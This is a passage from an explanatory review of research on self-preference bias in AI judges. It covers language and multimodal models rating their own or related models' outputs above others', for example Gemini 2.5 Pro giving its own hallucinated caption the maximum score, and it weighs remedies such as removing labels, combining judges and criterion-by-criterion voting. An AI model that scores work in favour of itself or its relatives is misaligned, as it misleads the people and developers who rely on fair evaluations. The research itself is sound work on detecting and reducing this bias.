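Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B both gave a selection more points when it was labeled as theirs, even though without labels they rated their own selections clearly lower than other models' selections. A strong model might have reason to favor work labeled as its own, since that work is likely to be better than average, but this explanation doesn't fit these two models.

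Labels had a weaker and more complicated effect on research proposals. Chae and colleagues had each of the ten models evaluate 90 proposals that the models had written and another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. So a label can change what a judge expects of a text as well as how generously the judge scores it.

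### Preference for related models

Models from the same family often share training data and methods, so one model's answers may seem familiar to another. Awuni and colleagues found that judges favored answers from their own family, and also measured how predictable those answers were to the judges. On average, judges gave each token a probability of about 50% in answers from their own family (a perplexity of about 2) and about 25% in answers from other families (a perplexity of about 4).

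They then adjusted the estimated preference for this difference. Belonging to the judge's family raised an answer's odds of winning by about 35% before the adjustment and by about 12% after it. On the log scale of the statistical model, the effect fell by 61%. A general measure of similarity in meaning and style did not predict the judges' preferences.

The share of the bias that familiarity causes may differ from 61%, because models that learned from the same material may find the same answers predictable and also share ideas about what makes an answer good. Awuni and colleagues suggest an experiment that changes how predictable an answer is without changing its quality. Mahbub and Feng's rewriting comes close to this, and the results suggested that both wording and agreement contribute to the bias.

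The same pattern appears when models judge image captions. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write captions for 4,500 pictures and score the captions. They adjusted for how lenient each judge was, then measured how many standard deviations each judge's rating of each model was from the average of all 12 judges. Every model rated its own captions above that average.

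These self-preference scores ranged from 0.49, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to about 3.0, for InternVL2.5-8B. They measure how much a judge stands out from the others, not how many points it adds. If 11 other judges all gave a model's captions the same rating, the model would get the maximum score, a little over 3, for rating itself even slightly higher.

One example does show a large gap in actual ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a caption that described stacked wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not in the picture. Most judges gave it a lower score than usual, but Gemini gave it the maximum.

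Koyama and colleagues also found favoritism between related models. Four models built on Qwen rated one another above average in 9 of 12 cases. LLaVA-1.5 favored two of its successors, which had inherited parts of its training data and, in one case, one of its components. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, made by competing companies, also favored each other. Models can therefore have similar preferences without belonging to the same family, and companies often don't publish enough about how they train their models to show why.

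### Remedies and the information they discard

Excluding judges related to the model being evaluated removes the tie completely. In Li's simulation of American grant committees, ignoring reviewers' ties made the funded research slightly worse, but a judge model has no private evidence about its own answer that would be lost by excluding it. Exclusion could still rule out the most capable judge available. In Mahbub and Feng's tests, larger models were more accurate judges overall, even though they were worse at rejecting their own mistakes.

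Researchers could test whether a model's relatives agree with human experts about its answers more often than unrelated judges do. If so, excluding the relatives would make the judging less accurate.

Developers can also combine judges from several families. Koyama and colleagues gave five judges different weights, chosen to match human ratings of captions. The combined judge had a self-preference score of 0.15, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone. It matched human ratings about as well as GPT-4o on one set of captions (56.4 versus 56.1, where 100 is perfect agreement) and slightly less well on another (59.0 versus 61.5). Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated, and Awuni and colleagues cite research showing that they often are.

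Removing labels is probably the simplest remedy, and it loses little information because the judge can still read the answer. Changing the answer's words is riskier. In Mahbub and Feng's study, replacing two words raised overall accuracy for six of nine judges, by as much as 5.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B. But it lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by 2.8 points, perhaps because DeepSeek-V3 also became less likely to choose its own answer when that answer was right. Mahbub and Feng report that another method, which alters the judge's internal calculations, reversed about half of the judge's correct decisions to choose its own answer.

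Wataoka and colleagues suggest giving a judge less weight on texts that are very predictable to it. This should reduce favoritism toward a familiar style, but it would also reduce the judge's influence on subjects it has learned well, where predictability is most likely to reflect real knowledge.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, changed the judging procedure instead. They first had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers by 20 other models to 100 requests, and kept pairs of answers with nearly equal scores. They then calculated

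*bias = share of pairs in which the judge chooses its own answer − share in which it chooses a designated answer when it wrote neither*

A judge's choice counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs and the designated answer in 43%, a bias of 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −23 points. Eight models favored themselves, nine favored others and three were close to neutral.

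The second share can't remove the effect of a judge's general taste in style, though Yang and colleagues intended it to. When a judge compares two other models' answers, the choice of designated answer is arbitrary, so the judge should prefer that answer in about half of its consistent decisions, whatever style it likes. A judge that likes long answers will therefore appear to favor itself if it writes long answers and to favor others if it writes short ones.

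In their remedy, the judge decides separately which answer is more relevant, accurate, deep, logical and clear. The answer that wins on at least three of the five wins overall. In four models with a strong bias toward themselves, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. LongCat's bias fell by 70%, so the average reduction for the other three was less than 20%. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning before giving a single overall verdict sometimes increased the bias.

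The judges could still identify clearly better answers under this procedure, but Yang and colleagues tested this only on pairs at least 2.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. When the answers are closer, the equal votes could discard important information. A judge might identify one answer as false and still have to choose it because it is more relevant, detailed and clearly written.
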